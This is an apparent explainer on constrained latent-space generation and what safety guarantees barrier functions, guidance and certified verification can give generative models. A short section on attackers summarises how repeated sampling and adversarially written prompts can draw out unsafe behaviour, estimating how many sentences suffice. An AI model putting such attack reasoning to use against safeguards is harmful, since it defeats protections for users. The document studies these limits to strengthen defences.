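# What guarantees constrained latent-space generation can give against unsafe outputs

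## How models generate through a latent space, and how that can be constrained

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, texts, designs or plans resembling its training examples. It usually starts from random numbers, uses them to produce a point in an internal vector space, called the latent space, and converts that point into the output. The point is called a latent vector, or simply a latent. Because every output comes from a latent, constrained latent-space generation tries to prevent unsafe outputs by keeping the model away from the latents that lead to them. Some methods have a mathematical proof that the constraint holds, usually under assumptions about the model.

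Much of the demand for constrained generation comes from robotics. A generative model can serve as a planner by producing a whole trajectory as one sample, but a trajectory that hits an obstacle is useless however natural it looks. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) expresses its requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for claims such as "this condition holds throughout the interval" or "this condition holds at some moment in the interval". *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) lists collision avoidance, joint limits and physical laws among the constraints people want to impose, along with filtering harmful images and toxic text. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (Zampini, Christopher and colleagues,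 2025) covers materials with a prescribed internal structure and images that must not infringe copyright. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful text that a language model produces when a user attacks it with adversarial prompts.

These uses differ in whether the safety requirement can be written as a formula, which matters for proofs. An engineer can write "the arm stays at least ten centimetres from the table" as an inequality. Nobody has an inequality for "harmful", so a second trained model usually has to classify images and text as harmful or not.

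### Three kinds of generator

*Deep generative models as the probability transformation functions* (Bondar, Trembovetskvi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main families of generative model all turn a draw from a simple probability distribution, typically the normal distribution, into a draw from the far more complicated distribution of real images or texts. Giacomarra and colleagues write the generator as a function G: Z → X, where Z is the latent space and X is the space of outputs. G is deterministic, so the same latent point z always gives the same output x, and all the variety in the outputs comes from the random choice of z.

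As a simple example, suppose the latent space is a plane with coordinates z₁ and z₂ (real ones have far more dimensions), and the generator draws z from the standard normal distribution centred on the origin. Every point inside a disc of radius 1 around (2, 0) decodes to an unsafe output, and every other point decodes to a safe one. Without constraints, about 8 percent of draws land in the disc and produce unsafe outputs.

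Models that generate in one pass fit this picture directly. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns noise into samples, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real data. After training, only the generator remains in use. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each training example to a latent, and a decoder, which maps latents to finished outputs and learns to rebuild the example. An ordinary autoencoder puts no condition on where the latents lie, so users don't know where to draw a new one. VAE training also pulls the latents towards the standard normal distribution, so a user can drop the encoder, draw z from that distribution and decode it. In the toy plane, either model draws a single point, and the output is unsafe if that point lies in the disc.

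Diffusion models take many small steps instead. In training, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a fixed process adds noise to each example until nothing but noise remains, and a network learns to run the process in reverse. Flow matching, a close relative, starts from the path itself: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as choosing a path from noise to data and then learning the velocity along it. On the simplest path, a straight line from a noise vector y to a training example x, that velocity is x − y, which the network learns as an average over many random pairs. Gadginmath and colleagues cover both families with one equation for the moving sample x:

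dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

Here f is the learned drift, dw is fresh random noise, and g(t) sets how much of that noise enters at time t. In flow matching, g is zero, so the starting point alone determines the result. The sampler is the procedure that solves this equation numerically, in a finite number of steps. Gadginmath and colleagues used 50 and 200 steps to generate pictures of bedrooms. Early steps set the coarse layout, and later steps fill in the detail.

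In the toy plane, a wandering path now replaces the dart. The decoder receives only the path's last point, so a path can cross the disc and leave it without causing harm.

A diffusion path can run directly in the space of outputs. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, that means moving a point with 196,608 coordinates, and each step requires a compute-heavy evaluation of the network. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) proposed compressing the images first. An autoencoder learns a smaller space that keeps what the eye would notice, diffusion runs in that space, and the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Stable Diffusion works this way. This saves a lot of computing, but it puts a second learned map between the sampling path and the picture. Zampini and colleagues point out that the denoising network is trained without the decoder, since its objective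 compares latents with latents. A rule about pixels applies directly to a path in pixel space, but it has to be translated back through the decoder before it can constrain a path in the compressed space.

Language models work differently again. They write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it:

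p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Bondar and colleagues fit this into their scheme by treating the random numbers that select the tokens as the model's input. Once those numbers are fixed, the text is fixed too. People who constrain language models usually work on the hidden states instead, which are the vectors that the network computes at its intermediate layers as it processes the prompt and the text so far. Tran and colleagues treat generation as a trajectory of these vectors. The network computes a hidden state, the sampler picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network computes the next hidden state from the longer text.

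For a language model, the toy path moves in jumps, each of which adds a token to the output, and the disc stands for hidden states that belong to harmful text. A diffusion path that enters the disc halfway can still end outside it, but a language model may already have produced part of a harmful answer by then. The jumps also depend on discrete choices, so they don't closely resemble the smooth motion of a diffusion path.

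### Describing the unsafe region

To keep a path out of the disc, one needs a description of the disc that a computer can use. The usual device comes from control theory, where engineers keep the state of a machine within bounds. They choose a barrier function h, a function that is zero or more at safe points and negative at unsafe ones. The safe set C is then

C = {z : h(z) ≥ 0}

and for the toy disc a suitable barrier function is

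h(z) = (z₁ − 2)² + z₂² − 1.

The value of h is 3 at the origin, 0 on the rim of the disc and −1 at its centre. The sign of h shows whether a point is safe, and its size gives some idea of how much room remains. Barrier functions for real tasks can be just as simple. Gadginmath and colleagues, for example, wanted a given picture of a window to appear at a fixed place in a generated image of a bedroom. They gave each pixel of the patch its own barrier function, a small tolerance minus the squared difference between the generated and wanted colours, with a weight that fades towards the edge of the patch.

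The gradient of h is the vector of its slopes, one for each coordinate, and it points in the direction in which h rises fastest:

∇h(z) = (2(z₁ − 2), 2z₂)

At the unsafe point (1.5, 0) this gives (−1, 0), which points left, the shortest way out. At the centre of the disc the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction. Standard software computes gradients for neural networks automatically, so a method can use them even where nobody could write the function down by hand.

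The toy case assumes that the unsafe region of the latent space is a known disc. In practice, a rule usually applies to outputs. If D is the decoder and h scores images, with h ≥ 0 meaning safe, then a latent z satisfies the rule when h(D(z)) ≥ 0. The latents that satisfy it are the preimage of the safe images under D. Zampini and colleagues note that the coordinates of a learned latent space do not correspond to explicit features of the image, so an image constraint cannot be written directly as a formula in the latent. One can still decode any particular latent and check the result, but this does not give the overall shape of the unsafe region, which may not be round or connected.

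Where even the rule for outputs has no formula, a learned critic takes the place of h. It is a model trained on labelled examples to score how safe a state is, or how safe its continuation will be. Tran and colleagues train theirs on hidden states. For a single critic b, their training objective comes down to

L = Σ over safe examples of max(0, −b(z)) + λ · Σ over unsafe examples of max(0, b(z) + ε)

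A safe example adds to the loss L only if b scores it below zero, and an unsafe example adds to L only if b scores it above −ε, where ε is a small margin. The weight λ sets how heavily mistakes on unsafe examples count. Once training has made L small, the states with b(z) ≥ 0 serve as the safe set. Tran and colleagues call b a classifier when they use it to sort states, and a barrier function when they use it to steer them.

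On the toy plane, training a critic means scattering labelled points and fitting a network to separate the two labels. The learned boundary will follow the disc where points are dense but may deviate from it where they are sparse. The labels can also be imprecise. Tran and colleagues label each response as a whole and apply that label to every token in it, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer are labelled unsafe in the training data.

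### Restricting, correcting and pushing

The most direct constraint acts before generation begins: let the generator draw only from latents known to be safe. If B is a set of such latents and p(z) the original distribution, the new one is

p(z | z ∈ B) = p(z) / p(B) for z in B, and 0 elsewhere,

where p(B) is the probability that an ordinary draw lands in B. Any two latents that remain keep their relative odds. In the toy plane four rectangles will do for B, namely everything to the left of the disc, everything to its right, and the strips directly above and below. Together they leave out the square that encloses the disc, so the restriction also discards the square's four corners, about 2.5 percent of all draws, although they are perfectly safe. The approach suits generators whose whole output follows from one draw. The hard part is to establish that a region of a real latent space is safe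 throughout, which certified guidance, the method of Giacomarra and colleagues, attempts with software that verifies neural networks.

A correction during sampling leaves the starting point alone and changes the path. Gadginmath and colleagues add a term u to the drift,

dx = [f(x, t) + u] dt + g(t) dw,

and at each step choose the smallest u that keeps the barrier function from falling too fast. A path far from the disc gets no correction. One that heads straight for it meets a push along ∇h as it nears the rim, and stops short or slides around. Because a random start may already lie in the unsafe region, this kind of barrier-controlled sampling begins with an enlarged safe set and shrinks it to the true one by the last step. Projection is a cruder correction. It lets the step happen and then replaces an unsafe point by the nearest safe one, so that (1.2, 0), just inside the toy disc, becomes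 (1, 0) on its rim. In language models the same idea appears as hidden-state steering, where Tran and colleagues use their critic as the barrier function and correct the hidden state between one token and the next.

Guidance, the oldest and most common of these techniques, only makes safe outputs more likely. A diffusion model already estimates ∇ log p(x), the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more typical of the training data. Classifier guidance, in the account of Lai and colleagues, adds the gradient of a classifier that estimates the probability of a wanted property c from the noisy sample:

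∇ log p(x | c, ω) = ∇ log p(x) + ω ∇ log p(c | x)

The number ω sets how strongly the classifier steers the samples. At ω = 1, the formula gives the true distribution of samples with property c, provided that both estimates are exact. Larger values make the samples follow the classifier more closely but usually reduce their variety. One-pass generators can be steered in a similar way, by following the gradient of a reward with respect to z towards latents whose outputs score higher.

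Guidance in effect multiplies the density at each point by p(c | x) to the power ω. Suppose c is "safe" and a classifier on the toy plane assigns a 1 percent chance of safety inside the disc and 99 percent outside. The share of unsafe draws then falls from one in twelve to about one in 1,100 at ω = 1 and about one in 110,000 at ω = 2, but no finite ω brings it to zero. These figures describe the ideal reweighted distribution, which a real sampler only approximates. Stronger guidance also carries a risk. Giacomarra and colleagues warn that when the model cannot meet a requirement, guidance may drive it away from anything resembling its training data, where its outputs become unreliable and satisfy the requirement only by chance.

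## What it means for an unsafe output to be unreachable

In the toy plane, drawing latents only from the four safe rectangles excludes unsafe outputs completely, while guidance at ω = 2 still lets about one in 110,000 through. Researchers use "guarantee" for complete exclusion and for several weaker claims. Comparing these claims requires knowing what each one assumes and whether it holds for every random draw, every prompt or every attacker.

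### Kinds of guarantee

A claim of complete exclusion contains no probabilities. If B is the set of latents that the system may use, G the generator and S the set of safe outputs, the claim is

G(z) ∈ S for every z in B.

Here, any z in B gives a safe output, even if an attacker picks it by hand. Giacomarra and colleagues prove a claim of this kind, that every latent in a box satisfies their specification. Their proof applies to one trained network, one written specification and one fixed value of the conditioning input, such as a vehicle's starting position, so a different starting position needs a new proof.

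A slightly weaker claim is that unsafe outputs have probability zero, or equivalently that outputs are safe almost surely:

P(G(z) ∉ S) = 0 for z from a stated distribution.

A probability of zero still allows exceptions that a random draw has no chance of hitting, such as a single unsafe point in the toy plane. The claim therefore holds for randomly drawn noise, but not against an attacker who can choose the latent. For a system that takes prompts, it also matters whether the probability is zero for every prompt or only for certain kinds.

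*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) proves an almost-sure result for text. A cost function assigns each token a non-negative cost for harm, and each response has a fixed budget. The system tracks the remaining budget, and once it runs out, the cost of the whole response becomes infinite. Any positive chance of an infinite cost makes the average cost infinite, so a rule for choosing tokens that has a finite average cost must stay within budget with probability one. The paper shows that the optimal rule has this property if its average cost is finite, and that one can search for it using the model's hidden states instead of its text.

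The theorem assumes that the cost function measures harm correctly, that a safe way of answering exists, and that the system follows the optimal rule. InferenceGuard, the program that Ji and colleagues built, only approximates that rule. It samples several continuations from the language model, scores them with a learned critic or the cost function, and keeps the best. On prompts from a public safety dataset, 91.04 percent of responses stayed within budget with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100 percent did with Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training. The Alpaca-7B result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the optimal rule, but it shows how far a working system can fall short of the guarantee. Ji and colleagues also explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is weaker than the usual meaning, and they leave jailbreaks (prompts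 written to defeat a model's safety training) to future work.

Without a proof, testing can support a statistical bound that puts the probability of an unsafe output below ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Here ε limits the share of unsafe outputs in future use, counted over both random prompts and random noise. If a team repeated the whole test many times, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would produce a false bound. The bound assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the judge of the outputs makes no mistakes. Because the bound is an average over prompts, it can hold even if some prompts produce an unsafe output every time. With ε = 0.001, one prompt in every 1,500 could do so, and an attacker would only have to find one of them.

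The weakest claim is that no unsafe output appeared in testing. On its own, it covers only the cases tested. Gadginmath and colleagues make this claim alongside their theorem, reporting that none of the final samples in their experiments violated the theorem's constraint.

### Why the probability is rarely zero

Suppose that the last step of a diffusion sampler moves the sample to a point m and then adds Gaussian noise:

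x₀ = m + σξ, with ξ ~ N(0, I) and σ > 0.

Suppose also that the method chose its correction before drawing ξ, so that the correction is already part of m. The density of the result in n dimensions is then

p(x₀ | m) = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖x₀ − m‖² / 2σ²).

An exponential is never zero, so this density is positive everywhere. The probability of landing in an unsafe region U is the integral of the density over U, so it is positive whenever U has positive volume. A better correction can reduce this probability by moving m further from U, but can't make it zero. The probability is still positive after averaging over all the paths the earlier steps might have taken, because an average of positive numbers is positive.

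If the sampler works in a compressed space, U is the set of latents that decode to unsafe outputs. Unless U is empty, it normally has positive volume. When the decoder D and the barrier function h are continuous and h(D(z)) is below zero at one latent, h(D(z)) is also below zero at every latent close enough to that one.

In the toy disc example, suppose a perfect correction brings the path to the origin, a distance of 1 from the rim of the disc, and the last step adds noise. The sample lands in the disc about 1.5 percent of the time with σ = 0.5, about 2 times in 100,000 with σ = 0.25, and about 5 times in 10²⁴ with σ = 0.1. So the argument rules out a claim of probability zero, but with little noise and a wide margin the remaining risk can be too small to matter. A related problem exists in continuous time, where *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions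 Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted a published probability-one guarantee with the example of unsteered random motion.

Language models face a similar obstacle at their output layer. This layer gives each token i in the vocabulary a score ℓᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Softmax gives every token with a finite score a positive probability. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this as a limitation and proposes a different function that can assign a probability of zero. Steering the hidden state changes the scores but leaves them finite, so every token keeps a positive probability at every step. A text of n tokens does too, because its probability is the product of the n token probabilities. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than R and the vocabulary has V tokens, each token has a probability of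 at least e^(−R)/V. With R = 20 and V = 50,000, this is about 4 in 10¹⁴ per token, so the lower bound for any particular ten-token text is far too small to matter in practice.

Real probabilities are usually well above this floor, partly because of how language models learn. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the training penalty for an observed token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so models learn to give some probability to nearly every token.

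### Small probabilities and attackers

An attacker can overcome a small probability of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows unless p is exactly zero. For example, if p is one in 110,000, then 110,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

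Choosing the prompt can work much faster. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ with weight α and a well-behaved component P₊ with weight 1 − α. A prompt s shifts the weights in the way that evidence shifts beliefs under Bayes' rule:

new odds of P₋ against P₊ = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

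Suppose the attacker writes text typical of the ill-behaved component. Each sentence then raises the log-odds of that component by more than β on average, where β measures how distinguishable the two components are. If the ill-behaved component starts with weight α, the attacker needs roughly ln((1 − α)/α)/β sentences to reach even odds. For α = one in a million and β = 1, that is about 14 sentences, and making α a thousand times smaller adds only about seven. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves prompts that bring it back.

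The proof by Wolf and colleagues assumes that the ill-behaved component exists and remains distinguishable from the rest of the model. The softmax argument doesn't establish this, since a harmful text can have a tiny positive probability without belonging to any such component. Their analysis is also restricted to models aligned by fine-tuning or prompting, so it doesn't directly cover models with steered hidden states. Their result is still a reason to distrust a small average failure rate as protection against someone who writes their own prompts.

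### What escapes these arguments

Both arguments depend on details of the sampler that a designer can change. The designer can truncate the starting distribution, as certified guidance does. For diffusion models, Giacomarra and colleagues also turn off the noise in every later step, so the starting latent is the only source of randomness.

Many samplers already have a noiseless last step. *Generative Models* (2026) and *Diffusion Models in Vision* (2022) both describe the standard diffusion sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step except the last. This removes the obstacle but does not by itself make the output safe. The sample before the last step still has positive density everywhere, so the output is unsafe with positive probability if the last step maps any region of positive volume into U. To rule this out, a correction must work from every point where the last step might begin.

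A sampler can also choose its correction after the noise is known. Gadginmath and colleagues note that this is possible because a sampler runs on a computer, which can draw the random numbers first. A robot in gusty wind can't do this. In the toy plane, if the noise would carry the sample to (1.5, 0), the correction subtracts 0.5 from the first coordinate and the sample stops on the rim. Their theorem therefore holds for every sequence of noise the sampler might draw, as long as the correction meets the required condition at each step. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a rare draw may require a very large correction, although Gadginmath and colleagues found suitable corrections throughout their experiments.

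For language models, the usual way to make some outputs unreachable is truncated decoding. At each step, the sampler keeps an allowed set A of tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the probabilities in A to sum to one. Top-k sampling puts the k most probable tokens in A. Top-p sampling uses the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Truncation makes some texts impossible, but it selects tokens by probability, not harm, so a harmful token stays in A whenever its probability is high enough. Under top-p sampling, the size of A also varies widely. According to Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling at p = 0.95 allows no other word. After "The", it can allow more than ten thousand.

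Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Each prompt then has a single possible answer, and only the choice of prompt can make the output unsafe. In some models certain tokens can never win at all. If v is the final hidden state and token i has score wᵢ·v + bᵢ, greedy decoding picks token t only when

(wᵢ − w_t)·v + (bᵢ − b_t) < 0 for every other token i.

Each of these inequalities confines v to one side of a plane, and a linear programme can determine whether any v satisfies them all. If none does, no steering of the hidden state can produce token t. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) reports a search of 7 language models and 143 translation models that found such tokens in 13 of the translation models. Most were rare and noisy vocabulary entries. The proof covers every hidden state, as a safety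 guarantee must, but it applies only to single tokens, and harmful text mostly consists of ordinary words.

### The argument in five premises

Even a method that avoids these obstacles needs several more things to be true before it can promise that no unsafe output will ever appear. The full argument has five premises:

1. The critic or specification marks the unsafe set correctly, so that every output it counts as safe really is safe.
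2. Sampling stays inside the marked safe set, provided that the corrections meet the method's condition at every step.
3. The corrections that the computer actually calculates meet that condition.
4. Safety in latent space carries over to the output, so that every latent in the marked set decodes to an output that the specification counts as safe.
5. Premises 1 to 4 hold for every input that the system will meet, including the prompt, any other conditioning value and the random noise.

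The premises imply that the system never produces an unsafe output. By premise 5, the other premises hold for every input the system will meet. The computed corrections meet the condition (premise 3), so the final latent lies in the marked safe set (premise 2). That latent decodes to an output that is safe according to the specification (premise 4), and any such output is actually safe (premise 1). Doubting the conclusion therefore means doubting at least one premise, and dropping a premise usually leaves a weaker conclusion rather than none.

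Even if the specification is incorrect, the system still satisfies it as written. For a robot arm that must stay ten centimetres from a table, this is most of what the designers wanted, but for a system that relies on a harm classifier, it means only that every output gets a safe score. The classifier's error rate on ordinary test data doesn't show how many of those outputs are harmful, because the method steers towards whatever the classifier accepts, including harmful outputs that it wrongly scores as safe.

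If sampling can leave the marked set even when every correction meets its condition, the guarantee is a probability rather than a certainty. For example, the sampler that corrects perfectly and then adds noise with σ = 0.5 has a 1.5 percent chance of ending in the disc.

When the computer only approximates the right corrections, the theorem describes an idealised sampler, and the evidence for the real one comes from experiments. This applies to the method of Gadginmath and colleagues. Their exact condition generally has no closed-form solution, so their program solves a linear approximation, and they give no uniform bound on how much violation can build up over a whole run. With such a bound, a designer could add a safety margin. If the error never pushed h more than η below its target, requiring h ≥ η would keep h at zero or above.

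A guarantee about latents extends to the image or text only if safe latents decode to safe outputs. This is true by definition when the method marks a latent z as safe exactly if h(D(z)) ≥ 0, where D is the decoder it will actually use. When a critic scores latents directly, it is an assumption that could be false. For latent diffusion models, Gadginmath and colleagues claim only that their certificate carries over up to the decoder's reconstruction error, which is the difference between an image and the version that the autoencoder rebuilds from it.

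A guarantee holds only for the inputs its evidence covers. For certified guidance, that may be a single starting position, and for Ji and colleagues, it may be prompts other than jailbreaks. Testing a random sample of prompts supports a claim about the average prompt from the same source, but that average may be a poor guide to the prompts an attacker would choose.

The premises can also hold most of the time without always holding. Suppose that, for inputs from a fixed distribution, premises 1 to 4 fail with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and ε₄. An unsafe output requires at least one failure, so

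P(unsafe output) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄,

whether or not the failures are related. Four premises that each fail 1 percent of the time give a bound of 4 percent. The bound depends on the distribution, and an attacker is free to search outside it for a single input on which any one premise fails.

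## Proving that a latent region yields only safe outputs

Certified guidance, the method of Giacomarra and colleagues, comes closer than ordinary guidance to a complete argument for safety. It draws latents only from boxes it has already checked, so it doesn't need to calculate corrections during sampling. Its proof for each box covers the whole generator, so nobody has to assume that a safe latent produces a safe output. The argument still assumes that the specification captures what people mean by safe and that the proof covers every condition the system will meet.

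### Bounding a function over a whole box

A box gives each latent coordinate a lower and an upper limit. It contains infinitely many latents, so testing them one by one can't prove them all safe. Verification software calculates with ranges instead. In the toy plane, one such box is the square where both coordinates lie between −0.8 and 0.8. In this box, z₁ − 2 lies between −2.8 and −1.2, so (z₁ − 2)² is at least 1.44, and z₂² is at least 0. The barrier function h(z) = (z₁ − 2)² + z₂² − 1 is therefore at least 0.44 throughout the box, which proves that every latent in it is safe.

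This technique, called interval arithmetic, can fail on the same function written another way. Multiplied out, the barrier function is

h(z) = z₁² − 4z₁ + z₂² + 3.

On the same square, z₁² is at least 0, −4z₁ is at least −3.2 and z₂² is at least 0, which gives only h(z) ≥ −0.2. That bound is true but too loose to be useful, because it combines the smallest value of z₁², at z₁ = 0, with the smallest value of −4z₁, at z₁ = 0.8, and z₁ can't take both values at once. A neural network reuses its inputs in thousands of places, so this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

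Linear relaxation reduces the slack by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the input. It replaces the curved parts of a function with straight lines that lie entirely above or below them. The line 1.6z₁ − 0.64, for example, never rises above z₁². Putting it in place of z₁², and 0 in place of z₂², gives

h(z) ≥ 2.36 − 2.4z₁.

On the square, the right-hand side is smallest at z₁ = 0.8, where it equals 0.44. The proof works again.

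In a neural network, the curved or bent parts are the activation functions. The common ReLU function returns its input x when x is positive and zero otherwise. If the software has already shown that x lies between −1 and 3, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and the line 0.75(x + 1). Working through the layers in this way produces two linear functions that enclose the network's output. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, give the general form:

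Ψz + α ≤ G(z) ≤ Φz + β for every z in the box,

where Ψ and Φ are matrices and α and β are vectors. A linear function takes its extreme values at the corners of a box, so the software can easily turn these expressions into a lowest and a highest possible output.

A box can fail a check even if every latent in it is safe. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that bound propagation is incomplete, which means it may return "unknown" even when the network satisfies the property. Complete verifiers eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, often by splitting the box and bounding the parts separately. Splitting the toy square at z₁ = 0.6 makes the failed interval proof succeed, because the two parts have lower bounds of 0.6 and 0.16. In a space with many dimensions, however, the number of parts can become unmanageably large.

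### Finding boxes and sampling from them

To look for promising latents, certified guidance needs a score for how well an output meets the specification. Signal Temporal Logic provides one, called robustness. If a path must always stay at least ten centimetres from a wall, its robustness is its smallest distance from the wall minus ten centimetres. If a requirement only has to hold at some moment, robustness is the highest score over time rather than the lowest. If two requirements must both hold, robustness is the lower of their scores. The path meets the specification if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

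The algorithm of Giacomarra and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random latent and follow the gradient of robustness uphill to a local peak z*.
2. Put a box around z* that extends 0.01 in each direction along every coordinate.
3. Bound, over the whole box, a function that equals 1 when the output meets the specification and 0 when it doesn't. If the lower bound is 1, the box passes.
4. Widen the box by 0.005 in each direction and check again, until a check fails or the box runs into another one. Keep the largest box that passed.
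5. Repeat from new random latents, up to 20 times for a GAN and 5 times for a diffusion model.

The gradient search only selects latents to try, so the proof doesn't depend on it. If the gradient is inaccurate, the search may stop at a poor latent, and the verifier will probably reject the box around it. This wastes time and may leave fewer certified boxes, but an inaccurate gradient can't cause a bad box to be certified, because the verifier's check doesn't depend on how the box was found. Giacomarra and colleagues also tried using the gradient to decide how far to widen the box along each coordinate. This found satisfying regions less effectively than widening all sides equally, though any box that passed would have been just as safe.

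Once the boxes B₁, …, B_M are ready, the generator draws only from their union B. Suppose box i runs from lᵢⱼ to uᵢⱼ along coordinate j, and let Φ(x) now stand for the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. The share of ordinary draws that land in box i is

p(Bᵢ) = Πⱼ [Φ(uᵢⱼ) − Φ(lᵢⱼ)],

and because the boxes don't overlap, p(B) is the sum of these shares. The new latent distribution is

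p(z | z ∈ B) = Σᵢ [p(Bᵢ)/p(B)] · p(z | z ∈ Bᵢ).

To draw a latent from B, the sampler picks box i with probability p(Bᵢ)/p(B). It then draws each coordinate from a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve cut off at the sides of the box and rescaled. The sampler draws only from B, and every latent in B produces an output that meets the specification, so the output meets it with probability one. The generator needs no retraining.

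The certificate also depends on the verifier's arithmetic. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers run the network with rounded ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that results very close to a property's boundary can change with the details of the computation. A safety margin, such as requiring eleven centimetres of clearance when ten is enough, can allow for this. Bugs in the verifier are harder to allow for. The competition penalises them by deducting 150 points for an incorrect answer, compared with the 10 it gives for a correct one.

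### Results on four planning tasks

Giacomarra and colleagues tested certified guidance on four tasks. In the maze task, an agent must travel through a U-shaped maze without coming too close to the walls. In the crossroad task, a car must stay on the road and turn left. In the obstacle task, a path must go around several obstacles to a fixed destination. In the city task, a drone must fly through three-dimensional space without hitting buildings. For each method, they counted how many samples it took to obtain 200 satisfactory paths. The acceptance ratio is 200 divided by that number.

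| Generator | Method | Maze | Crossroad | Obstacles | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Original | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| GAN | Guidance | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GAN | Certified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion | Original | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.09 | no result |
| Diffusion | Guidance | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.56 | no result |
| Diffusion | Certified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no result |

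Although none of the training paths in the maze and obstacle tasks hit anything, the original GANs produced satisfactory paths only 8 and 11 percent of the time. Guidance helped a great deal but unevenly. The certified scores follow from the proof. The two guided scores of 1.00 are weaker evidence, because a generator that failed once in 200 draws on average would still have more than a one in three chance of producing 200 good paths in a row.

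Certified guidance does most of its computation before it generates any paths. Producing 200 satisfactory GAN paths took about half a second from the certified boxes but about 20 minutes with guidance alone, because guidance runs a separate gradient search for each path. Verifying a box beforehand took about 2 minutes per round for a GAN and about 120 minutes per round for a diffusion model. A box that grows from 0.01 to 0.1 must pass 19 rounds, which at those rates takes 38 minutes for a GAN and 38 hours for a diffusion model.

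Diffusion models are harder to verify partly because their latent must have as many coordinates as their output. The bounds must also pass through the denoising network at every sampling step, and the slack from one step widens the range that enters the next. Giacomarra and colleagues therefore used only six steps, far fewer than the 50 or 200 in the bedroom experiments. They turned off the noise in those steps without retraining, because the noisy and noiseless samplers share the same training objective. They also shortened the paths, from 24 steps to 17 in the maze, and relaxed the specifications so that guidance could find any satisfactory latents. The diffusion rows of the table thus describe easier problems than the GAN rows. Even with these changes, the city task was too hard, since the third dimension enlarged the latent space and good samples required more denoising steps.

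Each certificate still covers only one starting position, and Giacomarra and colleagues leave guarantees over the whole range of conditions to future work. In principle, the verifier could treat the starting position as extra coordinates of the box, but a larger box gives looser bounds. Conditioning on a prompt is even harder, because there are far too many possible prompts to verify one at a time.

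The specification must be a formula that the verifier can evaluate. In these tasks, it constrains a list of positions, so the proof doesn't directly cover the movement between them. If two consecutive safe positions are far apart, the line between them may clip the corner of a wall unless the required clearance is large enough to prevent it.

### How little a box can hold

Loose bounds make the certified boxes smaller than necessary. In the toy plane, exact bounds allow a square around the origin to extend to ±1, where it touches the disc and contains 47 percent of ordinary draws. Interval arithmetic on the multiplied-out formula allows the square to extend only to ±0.75, where it contains 30 percent.

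The loss grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Giacomarra and colleagues matched the dimension of the GAN's latent space to the length of the path, so a 24-step path suggests a space of 24 dimensions. A standard normal number falls between −0.1 and 0.1 about 8 percent of the time. The probability that all 24 coordinates do so is

0.0797²⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

The normal density is highest at the origin, so no other box of the same size holds more probability than the central one. Twenty such boxes together hold at most about 9 × 10⁻²⁶ of the distribution. An ordinary draw would land in the central box about once in 2 × 10²⁶ attempts, so the sampler has to draw from the truncated distribution directly. Widening the box to ±1 raises its share to about one in 10,000, and widening it to ±2 raises it to about a third, but the verifier would then have to prove safety over a much larger region.

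The number p(B) measures how much of the original distribution the method keeps, and every latent it keeps is safe, however small that share is. A small share doesn't mean that the discarded latents are unsafe. In the maze, 8 percent of ordinary draws gave satisfactory paths, so if the boxes were as small as in this example, almost all of the safe latents would lie outside them.

Restricting generation to regions proven safe reduces variety. Nearby latents often produce similar outputs, so a planner with twenty small boxes may offer little more than twenty basic routes with slight variations. That may be enough for a robot that needs one good route, but it would be too little for most image generators, which are meant to produce varied images.

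Giacomarra and colleagues judged the variety of the GAN paths to be good overall, and in the crossroad task they could tell which areas of the latent space produced left turns and which produced right turns. They also concluded that the latents of certified samples were at least as likely under the original distribution as those of guided samples. Their figures support this for the GAN in all four tasks, but for the diffusion model the certified samples were less likely in all three tasks.

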